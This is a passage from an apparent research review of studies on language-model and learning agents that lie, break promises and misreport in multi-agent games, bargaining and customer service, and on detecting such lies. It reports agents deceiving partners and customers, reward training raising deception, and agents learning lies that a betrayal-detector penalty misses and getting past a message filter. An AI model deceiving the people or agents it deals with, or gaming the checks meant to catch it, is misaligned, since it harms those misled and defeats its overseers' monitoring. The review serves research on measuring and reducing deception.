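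This loss depends on the strong assumption that each agent is certain its partner reasons exactly one level below itself. A receiver that considered both simple and deceptive senders possible could test which it faced by rejecting an offer or two.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives the less sophisticated receiver another defence. The receiver compares the sender's behaviour with what it expected. If the two differ too much, it stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and switches to a policy meant to deter exploitation, even if it doesn't understand the deception. Updating beliefs by likelihood alone never exposes a sender who is pretending to be random, because a random sender is as likely to make twelve low offers in a row as any other particular sequence. The receiver can instead check whether the offers vary and average about half the money, as random offers should.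 In simulations, this defence led to more equal payoffs and less exploitation.

Without it, the deceptive sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected. The receiver's expectation rested on a false belief, so this figure does not show how much more the sender earned than it would have by being honest. Alon and colleagues do compare deception with honesty in their definition, which requires deception to earn the deceiver at least as much as any other policy. They also require the deceiver to reason more deeply than its victim. That condition fits their models but is too narrow for learning agents in general, because Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish robot misled its teammates without a built-in model of their beliefs.

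## Do language-model agents keep their promises in repeated games?

A language model can play a repeated game without any training on it. Researchers describe the rules in a prompt, add the latest moves and messages before each round, and ask the model for its next message and move. The model can react to what has happened so far, but its parameters stay fixed, so rewards don't teach it to lie the way they taught Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish robot. Whether it keeps its promises depends on its earlier training and on how the researchers word the prompt.

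### One model with three personas

In November 2026, Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared benevolent, neutral and deceptive agents, all copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. The researchers told the agents that each round had a 70% chance of leading to another. This is above the 50% that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation, but a tenth of actions were flipped at random, which makes cooperation harder to sustain.

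The personas' prompts differed in only one passage. The researchers told benevolent agents to care about the opponent's payoff as much as their own and to have no wish to deceive, but to defend themselves against exploitation. Neutral agents had no motive beyond their own payoff. Deceptive agents were told that they were self-interested and "may consider how to mislead or deceive" the opponent. This wording permits deception without ordering it, but it also stresses selfishness, so comparing deceptive agents with neutral ones can't fully separate the effect of lying from the effect of selfishness. A self-interested agent told not to lie would have been a better control.

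The neutral agents had a 1.1% rate of broken promises, against 84% for the deceptive agents. The low rate is weaker evidence of promise-keeping than it looks, because each agent chose its action before writing its message. The researchers then reminded it of its choice and asked what, if anything, it wanted to say about it. An honest agent only had to describe a decision it had already made, so it faced no later temptation to break its word.

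Benevolent agents meant to cooperate in only 33% of rounds with messages and 28% without. They still broke no promises, because they did not promise cooperation when they were about to defect.

The table shows the average points per round with messages allowed.

| Agent | Against a neutral partner | Against a deceptive partner | Against a benevolent partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
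| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

With every partner, the deceptive agent earned less than either of the other two agents would have in its place, even though it outscored a neutral partner. With a tenth of actions flipped, two agents that always tried to defect would average 1.29 points each, and two that always tried to cooperate would average 2.89. The deceptive agent's score was much closer to the average for mutual defection.

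Tirapongprasert and colleagues used these payoffs to model a population in which a persona becomes more common when it earns more than average. The deceptive persona died out when the game included messages. In 26% of the resampled payoff tables for the game without messages, it could hold on to a population it had already taken over.

Messages helped honest pairs recover from accidents. After both players had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, and by round 20 both were defecting permanently. In a game with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

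### Does the content of the message matter?

Some of this benefit may come from having any text in the prompt. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between copies of four small models. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and three others with less conflict. Agents that exchanged one sentence before each move changed their action between rounds 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for silent agents. Mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and payoffs rose too.

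Lorè and colleagues measured how steadily agents played, not whether they told the truth. Much of the instability also occurred in only two of the models. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents switched action at every opportunity, even in a game where cooperating is always the better choice.

The researchers then replayed Qwen's decisions with different messages in the prompt. The partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, but unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For another model, Falcon, unrelated text worked about as well as the real message. More cooperation therefore does not prove that agents relied on each other's promises. Running the same control on Gemma would show how much its forgiveness depended on what its partner wrote.

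### Why deception paid in a public good

Tirapongprasert and colleagues got the opposite result when they put four agents in a public good game. Each round, each agent either harvests apples or cleans up pollution. Harvesters split the apples equally, while cleaners get nothing that round. Pollution rises by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners keep it level. The harvest shrinks once pollution passes 15 units and reaches zero at 100. Every agent reads all the messages and sees who harvested and who cleaned.

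The table shows points per round when one deceptive agent joins three benevolent ones, along with two honest baselines. The group averages are calculated from the published totals.

| | With messages | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 7.13 | 3.76 |
| Each of its three benevolent partners | 1.38 | 2.14 |
| Neutral agent in the same seat | 1.50 | 4.03 |
| Average member of the group with the neutral agent | 2.17 | 2.30 |

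When the agents could send messages, the deceiver earned far more than its partners, a neutral agent in its place, or the average member of an honest group. Without messages, it earned slightly less than the neutral agent, so its selfish instructions alone gave it no advantage. With three neutral partners, it did even better, earning 7.87 to their 1.21.

In 43.1% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent had pledged to clean. Its partners cleaned in 71–78% of rounds when the group could talk and in 62–63% when it could not. At the lower rate, three partners supply about 1.9 cleaners per round, just short of the two needed to keep pollution steady. At the higher rate, they supply 2.1 to 2.3, which is enough without the deceptive agent's help.

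Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a victim can punish the cheat alone. In the two-player game, a cheated partner can stop cooperating, and only the cheat loses the benefit. In the public-good game, nobody can exclude one member from the harvest, so a partner that stops cleaning in response punishes the other honest agents as much as the deceiver. It leaves an extra 4 units of pollution, and when pollution is above the 15-unit limit, this reduces the whole group's harvest by about 5% of a full harvest every round until someone removes it.

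The partners could have limited the exploitation by harvesting too, but they could not have ended it without damaging the resource. If two of them had cleaned each round while the third harvested, pollution would have stayed level and the deceiver would have gotten half the apples instead of the 63% it actually got.

The researchers also point out that a public message leaves no particular partner responsible for challenging a lie. The two games also differ in group size and payoffs, so they do not isolate the effect of exclusion. Letting the agents vote a member out of the harvest could test that effect directly. Muting only the deceiver would also help, because the silent games removed the honest agents' messages to each other along with the lies.

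Surprisingly, the group with a deceiver collected more in total, 11.27 points per round compared with 8.67 for the group with a neutral agent. The honest agents cleaned too much. Apples go to waste only when nobody harvests, which rarely happens when one agent harvests most of the time. Even if an honest group had collected 11.27 points, each member would have averaged only 2.8, much less than the deceiver got.

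### Promises that the researchers assigned

Larger models appear much less reliable in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-shot games with three to five players. The researchers assigned each model a promise by telling it what it had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. They repeated this for every distinct combination of announcements. On average, the models broke 56.6% of these assigned promises.

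A model could score highly on this test by ignoring the supposed promise. If it picks the action it thinks best, and the assigned promises are spread evenly over the options, it will break half of them in the three games with two options and five-sixths in the three games with six, or 66.7% overall. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% overall, with 50% in each two-option game and 83% in each six-option game, as one would expect from a model that gave the promises no weight. At the other extreme, Qwen3-30B broke 29.4% overall and none in a game where keeping the promise meant giving money to a common pool at a personal loss.

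Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. Most of the models usually gave no sign of recognising that they were breaking a promise. But the models were asked for only brief reasoning and may have had little cause to discuss an announcement they had not written.

For each scenario, the study compares what an agent would earn by breaking its promise with what the same agent would earn by keeping it, which is the right baseline for measuring temptation. Where a lie could help the model without hurting the group, models told such a lie 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% where the lie would help the model at the group's expense.

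These calculations assume that everyone else keeps their promises, which is questionable when the models break more than half of theirs. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, a volunteer earns nothing, while the others earn 1 point if anyone volunteers and lose 5 if nobody does. A player who breaks a promise to volunteer therefore gains a point only if somebody else keeps theirs.

### Lies planned in advance

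In *When Agents Lie*, the same team (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. Each round, an agent privately planned what to do and what to announce, made its announcement, and chose its action after seeing the others' announcements. It then rated how much it trusted each of the others, and it saw those ratings before the next round.

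No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another. Across games, the share of announcements broken ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick.

The diner's dilemma shows that the rate is not very informative by itself. Five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 points and costs 2, while an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Each diner nets 3 points if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one. If only one diner switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one, that diner gains 3.8 points, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

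GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their promises in this game by announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. Llama agents broke 98.4% of theirs by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. The GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00 points each, and the Llama agents earned 2.99. The Llama agents' false announcements harmed nobody, so they were not betrayals.

Whether GPT-5.2 gained by lying depends on the baseline. Its partners also lied and earned the same as it did. Under the game's rules, an agent that kept its promise while the other four broke theirs would have lost 1.8 points, so each agent was 3.8 points better off for lying. But if all five had been honest and ordered cheaply, each would have earned 3 points instead of 2.

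In the games with the most deception, agents had written the lie into their private plan in over 90% of cases. This is partly because the researchers asked each agent to plan its action and its announcement separately, told it to maximise its own outcome, and showed it the plan again before it spoke and acted. By contrast, Tirapongprasert and colleagues found no sign of the coming betrayal in their deceptive agents' private reasoning. A classifier trained on that text did no better than chance at distinguishing planned defections from rounds in which the agent had meant to cooperate.

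Repetition made some agents more honest. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, about nine in ten announcements were false in the first round. By the fourth, all of them were true, and the agents' trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. But the agents ordered the expensive dish throughout, and their announcements became true because they stopped promising to cooperate.

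In the volunteer's dilemma, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10% to more than 33%, and only 4.5% of those breaches appeared in its plans. In a public-goods game, Llama broke 83–91% of its announcements throughout all ten rounds.

A lone Llama agent also did badly among other models in the diner's dilemma. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 points to their 2.62, which implies that it ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds while they ordered the expensive one. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments and the other models do not. That fits poorly with its behaviour in all-Llama groups, where each agent heard the others announce expensive dishes and ordered the cheap one anyway, so Llama may just tend to order the cheap dish regardless of announcements.

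Some evidence suggests that Llama trusted the other agents' announcements. Among GPT-5.2 agents, it earned less when it announced last, after hearing all the others, than when it announced first. The payoffs imply that it ordered cheaply in about 47% of rounds when it announced last, compared with 31% when it announced first. Even the Claude agents earned 2.62 points, less than the 3 that a fully cooperative group would have earned.

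### Threats that agents did not carry out

Bhandary and colleagues ran a sustainability game in which 20 copies of GPT-5-mini managed industry and armies, and could attack their neighbours to seize industrial capacity. All of them would lose if they exhausted a shared biosphere. Each turn, they announced whom they would attack on the next turn. Permission to lie raised the share of false announcements from 44% to 65%. Most of the increase came from agents attacking a target other than the one they had named, which rose from 17% to 34% of announcements.

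Some of these mismatches may be changes of plan. The intended victim could have built up its army or been eliminated between the announcement and the attack, and the study did not record what the agent intended when it spoke.

Only 0.4–2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack, but this does not show that promises of peace were reliable, because most announcements may have been threats. If one announcement in ten promised peace, a rate of 2% would mean that agents broke a fifth of those promises. Showing agents how often their neighbours had kept their word made attacks after a promise of peace rarer but left the overall rate of lying about the same.

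Although many announcements were false, they reduced the share of runs that ended with the biosphere exhausted from 40% to 7%. They also reduced the average agent's chance of surviving from 65% to 35%, because attacks eliminated more agents. Bhandary and colleagues did not compare how liars and truthful agents fared within the same run.

### Reports that a partner cannot check

An agent is more exposed when it depends on a partner's report than when it hears a partner's threat. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a relay task in which one agent knows the value of every cell on a grid, from −1 to 2. Each round, this agent receives four target cells and reports their values to its partner. The partner chooses a cell using only that report, and the informed agent then picks from the rest. Over eight trials of four rounds, the informed agent misreported 72 of 128 values,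 or 56%. The rate in individual trials ranged from 37.5% to 75%.

The agent's instructions made lying the best strategy, though they didn't tell it to lie. It was to maximise the team's score first and its own second. In one round, the two best cells were worth 2 and 1. The agent reported the first as 0 and the second as 2, so its partner took the cell worth 1 and left the cell worth 2 for the agent. Under the rules, an honest agent would have ended up with 1 point, so the lie gained the agent a point at its partner's expense without changing the team's total of 3.

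This also helps explain the error rate. An agent can swap the apparent values of the two best cells by misreporting two of the four cells, and that alone makes 50% of its reports false. Hiding the best cell might give the same advantage with only one false report.

False reports were rare in a simulated trading firm. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) had two traders report their positions to a manager who could not verify the reports. All the agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B. When the manager divided capital between the traders based on these reports, they misreported 4 of 1,200 positions. When a fixed rule set their budgets from what they had actually done, so that lying gained them nothing, they misreported 23.

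The traders therefore lied less often when lying could have helped them. But Zhang and colleagues did not establish that a false report would have won a trader more capital. The trader's capital fell slightly on average after the three misreports that came before an allocation, but three cases are too few to settle the question. Traders withheld useful information from each other more often than they lied. Under the fixed rule, withholding rose from 1.7% to 6.1% of decisions when the firm's founder put any competitive pressure on them.

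*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in a game where agents needed facts from each other. Some models withheld information even though they lost nothing by sharing it and the researchers had told them to maximise the group's success. They also gained nothing by withholding it, so a partner's loss does not by itself show that an agent was pursuing its own interest.

### Why the rates differ so much

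| Study | What the researchers checked | False or broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues, neutral agents | Promise to cooperate | 1.1% |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues, deceptive agents | Promise to cooperate | 84% |
| Shi and colleagues, one-shot games | Promise assigned by researchers | 56.6% |
| Shi and colleagues, repeated games | Agent's own announcement | 0–98.6% |
| Bhandary and colleagues, no permission to lie | Next turn's attack | 44% |
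| *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* | Value of a grid cell | 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues, reports could affect capital | Trader's position | 0.3% |

Differences between models cannot explain this spread, because the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, misreported 0.3% of its positions in the trading firm but broke 58.9% of the promises that researchers assigned to it in the one-shot games.

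The agent's task seems to matter more. Lies were rare when a trader had to state a fact about its own position and when a neutral Gemma agent described a choice it had just made. Agents went against their word much more often when they had to announce a future action and then choose again, with new information and an instruction to maximise their own payoff. Some of those broken announcements were lies, but others were changes of mind or, in the one-shot games, promises that the model had never made. The relay task is the exception, since its agent often misreported plain facts when doing so won it a better cell and did not conflict with its duty to the team.

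The relay task also provides the clearest example of harmful lies that nobody requested or permitted. Agents told such lies in the repeated games too, such as GPT-5.2's false promises to order cheaply, although the researchers had prompted agents to plan their words and actions separately. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, agents lied substantially only when their prompt allowed it.

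Few of the experiments measured what a liar would have earned by being honest. Tirapongprasert and colleagues came closest by replacing the deceiver with a neutral agent, but the two agents' instructions differed in more than honesty. Shi and colleagues calculated the honest payoff in the one-shot games instead of playing them out. Researchers could easily extend the relay task to measure the gain from lying. A program could pass on the true values while the informed agent chose its own cells as before, and the difference in the agent's score would be that gain.

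## Does further training make language-model agents deceive more?

The prompted agents in the repeated games kept the same parameters regardless of how their games turned out. Other researchers used results to change the agent, either by retraining the model on what earned a high reward or by having it rewrite its own instructions after a game. Deception rose in some of these experiments and barely changed in others, while training aimed at honesty usually reduced it. Researchers usually compare the trained model with the same model before training, which shows what the training changed but not how much reward lying earned, because the untrained models often lied too.

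### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a bidding game in which two agents compete for a contract. Each bidder has a private profile listing its true costs, skills and delivery time. GPT-4o plays the client, who reads only what the bidders write and picks a winner. Another copy of GPT-4o compares the bidders' statements with their profiles and counts the false claims. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can truthfully claim to meet the terms.

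After a session, the agent learns whether it won, considers why, and rewrites its strategy. Each agent did this only once, and its parameters did not change. The table shows averages calculated from the published results for six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | Deception not mentioned: before | After | Deception permitted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a false claim | 88% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
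| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% | 7% | 41% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that agents become more deceptive because deception helps them win. But the agents were already lying in most sessions before further training, and their win rate then rose far more than their rate of lying. They may have learned to tell more useful lies, or simply to write better bids.

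Some of the apparent improvement may come from how the study counted wins. The "before" win rates match those for sessions in which each bidder makes a single proposal. In those sessions, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 16%, although the client's instructions require it to name one of them the winner.

Permission to deceive produced more fabrication but little or no extra success. In debates where the bidders could question each other, permission raised the first bidder's average from 3.2 to 4.2 false claims per session, while that bidder's average win rate fell from 36% to 29%. Ying and colleagues infer that restrained lying works better than indiscriminate lying. However, both bidders had permission, and one bidder's win is the other's loss, so permission could not have raised both win rates. Giving permission to only one bidder would be a better test.

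For three of the models, the researchers also steered the rewriting towards honesty or deception. Gemini won every contract in the original scenarios with honesty guidance, so honest-sounding strategies could succeed. But they carried over less well than deceptive ones when agents took a strategy from one scenario into nine new ones. In the new scenarios, Qwen won 67% of contracts after honesty guidance and 100% after deception guidance.

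However, the auditor counted 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session from the honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi agents, compared with about 3.7 after unguided rewriting. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as greater rhetorical effort, but they define it as the number of false claims. The study therefore has no honest baseline, which could be provided by a program that wrote bids using only true statements from the profile.

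### Training on profit or popularity

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to haggle for its own profit. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum. In each round, both name a price and send a message. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they never agree, neither earns anything.

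The researchers first tested five other models without training them. When one agent knew both limits and its partner knew only its own, a GPT-5.2 judge rated the informed agent's honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (fully helpful, even against its own interest). The averages fell between 1.0 and 1.3. In one negotiation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

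This did little to help the informed agents, who got only 28–42% of the gains from trade because they opened with softer offers and conceded more. Their uninformed partners did better because they often opened with demands beyond what the informed agents could accept.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that rewarding Qwen3-8B for profit during training made it a better but less honest bargainer, and this held across several training set-ups. This is the clearest evidence here that reward can make language-model agents more deceptive towards each other. It does not show how much the deception added to profit, since an agent can also get a better price by making tougher offers.

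When the buyer and seller trained together, they settled into aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller, and their combined profit fell below that of the untrained pair. Every deal splits the full difference between the buyer's and seller's limits, whatever the price, so the combined profit could fall only because more negotiations ended without a deal. As in the prisoner's dilemma, training each agent to earn more for itself reduced what the pair earned together.

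Training models to write what readers prefer can have a similar but usually smaller effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between the two versions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winning one. A second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

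After training, Llama-3.1-8B's sales pitches beat those of the original model about 56% of the time. The share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41% with the first method and 2.60% with the second, or roughly one and three more misleading pitches, respectively, across 1,024 test products. The largest increase was in Qwen3-8B's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

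El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content, including populist rhetoric, and found increases in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. But harmful content and success did not always rise together. With the first method, Qwen's sales pitches became hardly any more popular, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The Qwen result suggests that training can make falsehoods more common even when they are not what wins over readers.

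### When the listeners train too

The readers in these popularity contests never learned to distrust the writers. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) trained both the deceivers and their targets in a simplified simulation of New York City, where 150 navigators try to reach their destinations while 100 deceivers try to steer them past billboards. All the agents start as copies of Qwen3-4B, and the navigators do not know which agents are deceivers.

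After each round, the researchers retrained both groups with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate examples labelled good or bad. A good example for a navigator was a sensible step towards its destination, while a good example for a deceiver was advice that led past a billboard. A larger model wrote additional examples for each round.

| | Untrained | Generation 8 | Generation 10 |
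|---|---|---|---|
| Navigators that reached their destination | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Navigators that passed a billboard | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Navigators that arrived without passing one | 17.3% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Deceivers' billboard suggestions followed at once | 6.6% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Other navigators' safe suggestions followed at once | 11.8% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| Deceivers' long-term influence | 95.7% | 94.0% | 93.0% |

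By generation 10, the navigators were better at reaching their destinations but no better at avoiding billboards. Even in generation 8, which had the lowest exposure, only eight fewer navigators passed a billboard than before training, a difference that could easily be chance.

The navigators also used a crude strategy, ignoring most advice regardless of who gave it. But they became slightly more selective with training, following safe suggestions from other navigators 2.3 times as often as billboard suggestions from deceivers, up from 1.8 times before.

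The deceivers' influence fell slightly, but the measure is a poor guide to how well they lied. It is the share of their encounters involving a navigator that passed a billboard at any point, even before the two met. Among navigators that never met a deceiver, 49.5% still passed a billboard. Sinha and colleagues found a rate of 94.8% among those that met deceivers more than once. Longer journeys may explain some of the difference, since they bring more encounters and more billboards.

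From the start, the deceivers' prompt told them to lie, so training did not introduce the lying. The experiment tested whether practice made their lies more effective and found no sign that it did. But both groups were changing, so the deceivers may have improved while the navigators improved just as much. Testing each generation of deceivers against the original navigators, kept frozen, would show whether the deceivers improved.

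### Checking what the agent knew

A false statement can be a mistake rather than a lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests whether the model knew the truth. Before playing a customer-service agent, the model answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund to their card. It then receives private instructions that give it a business reason to deny the refund but do not mention lying. The results include only conversations in which the model answered the neutral question correctly, and a judge must quote a false claim from the conversation to record a lie.

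The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations selected either by outcome, favouring the company or the customer, or by whether the judge had found a lie. The table shows how often the agent lied when it had a business incentive, and how often its lies succeeded in control conversations without one. In most cases, a lie succeeded if the customer missed it and did not get what they were owed.

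| Conversations used for fine-tuning | Lied, before | Lied, after | Lies that succeeded, before | Lies that succeeded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company got its preferred outcome | 51% | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| Customer got what they were owed | 51% | 40% | 48% | 62% |
| Judge found a lie | 47% | 52% | 41% | 77% |
| Judge found no lie | 47% | 45% | 41% | 76% |

Rewarding the company's preferred outcome did not clearly increase lying. Rewarding the customer's outcome reduced it by 11 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 18). The largest measured increase, 8 points, came from a different training method, which used the judge's labels to teach the model to prefer deceptive conversations. The interval for that estimate ran from −1 to 15, so a modest increase remains possible.

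The lies became more successful after fine-tuning on the judge's selections, whether or not those contained lies, so the direction of the grading cannot explain the change. Practice with these conversations may have made the agent more persuasive in general. The result is imprecise, with intervals running from 11 points to more than 60. Lies are rare in the control conversations, at no more than 2.1% for any of the 16 models with published rates, though Llama-3.1-8B is not among them. When the agent had an incentive to lie, customers caught its lies about as often as before fine-tuning.

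Honesty training has also reduced deception among agents in groups. *When Agents Collude* (2026) compared seven models acting alone and together, and each showed more persistent deception in a group. For six of the seven, fine-tuning on honesty followed by a further stage of training led to a lower group rate than fine-tuning alone. For Gemma-3-27B, the further stage cut the rate from 26.5% to 3.8%.

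### Why the results differ

Reward can reinforce lying only if lies lead to reward often enough for the model to learn from them. In KnownLieBench, the company got its preferred outcome in only 10% of the untrained model's conversations, while the customer got what they were owed in 49%, so the company's side had far fewer successful conversations to learn from. The bargaining game gives much more feedback. The five untrained models reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time, and any improvement in the price raised an agent's reward. If Qwen3-8B was similar, it could learn from nearly every negotiation.

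Training may also have been too short. In another KnownLieBench experiment, the model learned from complete new conversations, but for only 50 steps, and lying changed by 2 points in either direction. The method compared four attempts at the same situation, so the reward provided no training signal when all four earned the same. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, about the rate the model achieved during training, this would happen in roughly 41% of groups.

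Further training does not always increase the reward. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to persuade a buyer to visit a house. They measured deception by how far the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs from the truth. Training on success barely changed the deception score, from 0.42 to 0.44, but the task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a more successful seller would deceive more. Training against deception cut the deception score to 0.11, with the same task reward of 0.40.

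Whether further training increases deception probably also depends on the listener. The client in the bidding game and El and Zou's readers could not check claims. The customer in KnownLieBench could look up the policy and the case record, and caught about 70% of the untrained agent's lies when the agent had an incentive. Being caught that often gives an agent much less reason to learn to lie more. Training the listener should further reduce the reward for lying, as it did for Blumenkamp and Prorok's robots. The New York simulation supports this only weakly, because its navigators mostly ignored advice from the start.

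Finally, the studies define deception differently. Ying and colleagues call a session deceptive if it contains one false claim, so the rate has little room to rise from 88%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues lower an agent's honesty score even for withholding information. El and Zou's measure includes invented details, such as calling a watch case silicone when the product description never mentions the material. The model might not have known that this was false.

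KnownLieBench is stricter, but its opening question checks only whether the model knows what the customer is owed, not whether it knows that a fee or deadline it mentions is invented. Across 15 models, about a third of the lies told under the incentive came in conversations where the agent also told the customer at some point about the option they were owed. Excluding these lies lowers the average lying rate from 21.9% to 14.7%.

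Researchers could test these explanations in the bargaining game. They could train the same model for the same number of steps against partners that can look up the model's price limit and partners that cannot, with some of each kind frozen and some still learning. They could also train an agent that can choose its prices but can send only true messages. Comparing its profit with the original model's would show how much of the profit came from lying.

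## Can betrayal be detected and trained away?

In many games, partners have no records to check a message against, unlike the customers in KnownLieBench. Researchers have therefore tried to detect lies from an agent's behaviour and penalise them during training, or to change the game so that agents no longer gain from betrayal.

### A detector for the food game

Pittaras tried detection first. After training Alice in the food-location game, Pittaras ran 500 episodes with her and recorded 33 features of play, including the agents' hunger, rewards and messages. Some features were running totals. A small neural network learned to predict which of the resulting 4,982 cases, about ten per episode, were betrayals.

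The network reached a macro F1 score of 68.35%, compared with 49.36% for a chance baseline. An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for betrayals and honest cases, so both count equally even when one is rarer. Randomly guessing each label as often as it occurs gives a macro F1 of about 50%, no matter how common betrayal is.

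The score does not show how often the detector is wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 cases are betrayals, and a detector catches 70 of them but also flags 10 of the 20 honest cases. Its macro F1 is 69%, and it is right 80% of the time. Flagging every case would also be right 80% of the time, but with a macro F1 of only 44%. The detector can partly distinguish betrayals from honest cases, but it wrongly flags half of the honest ones. Pittaras does not report how common betrayals were, so the real rate of false accusations could be higher or lower than in this example.

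The score may also be too high. Cases from the same episode resemble each other, so if one episode supplied both training and test cases, the detector would do worse on new games.

### Why the penalty did not make agents honest

Pittaras then used the detector's estimated probability of betrayal as a penalty on the agent's reward. Betrayal scores fell almost to zero, but the agents seemed to have learned to lower their scores without becoming honest.

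Suppose the penalty is λd, where d is the detector's estimate and λ is its weight. An agent can lower d by telling the truth, which means giving up food, or by lying in a way the detector misses, which may mean giving up nothing. If a lie gains the agent 1 point before the penalty, λ is 2 and the detector gives most lies a d of 0.7, a typical lie loses 0.4 points overall, but a lie with a d of 0.1 still gains 0.8. Even if only one lie in twenty scores that low at first, training makes such lies more common and the others rarer.

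A detector's accuracy on old behaviour therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy once an agent has trained against it. Training favours behaviour that the detector misclassifies, and may also lead the agent into behaviour absent from the detector's training data. Xue and colleagues' saboteur similarly learned to get past a frozen message filter. Pittaras planned to give the detector more data, a larger network and sequences of past behaviour, and to remove irrelevant features. These changes might leave the agent fewer errors to exploit, but a low score from the detector would still need confirmation from a measure not used in training.

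A useful control would penalise Alice whenever her message named an empty tile, except in rounds when Bob's grid held no food. If she became honest, that would suggest the problem had been the detector rather than the use of a penalty. But this control is possible only because the program has access to the food's location.

### What does a proposer gain if you trust it?

A detector might be harder to fool if it examined how a lie would benefit the sender. *Should I Trust You?* describes CTRL-D, a method that does this in Diplomacy. CTRL-D translates a message into the orders that the sender wants the recipient to give and the orders that the sender promises in return. It then uses Cicero's value function, which estimates how well each player will do, to compare what would happen if the players acted differently. The values below are invented.

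| Recipient | Sender | Recipient's value | Sender's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its own plan | Keeps the promise | 20 | 21 |
| Accepts the proposal | Keeps the promise | 26 | 27 |
| Accepts the proposal | Breaks the promise | 12 | 30 |
| Follows its own plan | Breaks the promise | 19 | 22 |

In the method's terms, the recipient would gain 6 by accepting an honest offer (the "bait") and lose 14 if it accepted and the sender broke the promise (the "switch"). A sender that planned to break the promise would gain 8 from being trusted (its "edge").

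The edge compares what a liar gains when the recipient believes it with what it gains when the recipient ignores it. It does not measure how much the sender gains by lying instead of keeping its word, and that gain is only 3 in this example. An honest partner's offer can therefore look suspicious. CTRL-D combines the three values with the wording of the message, using a classifier trained on games in which human players marked their own lies.

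In a test on 1,000 human messages, 80 of which were lies, CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, so its precision was 95% but its recall was only 24%. The false alarm was a proposal from Germany to Russia that Germany kept, though it could have profited from breaking it. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, asked to judge the messages directly, caught 55% of the lies, but it flagged nearly half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of the flagged messages were lies.

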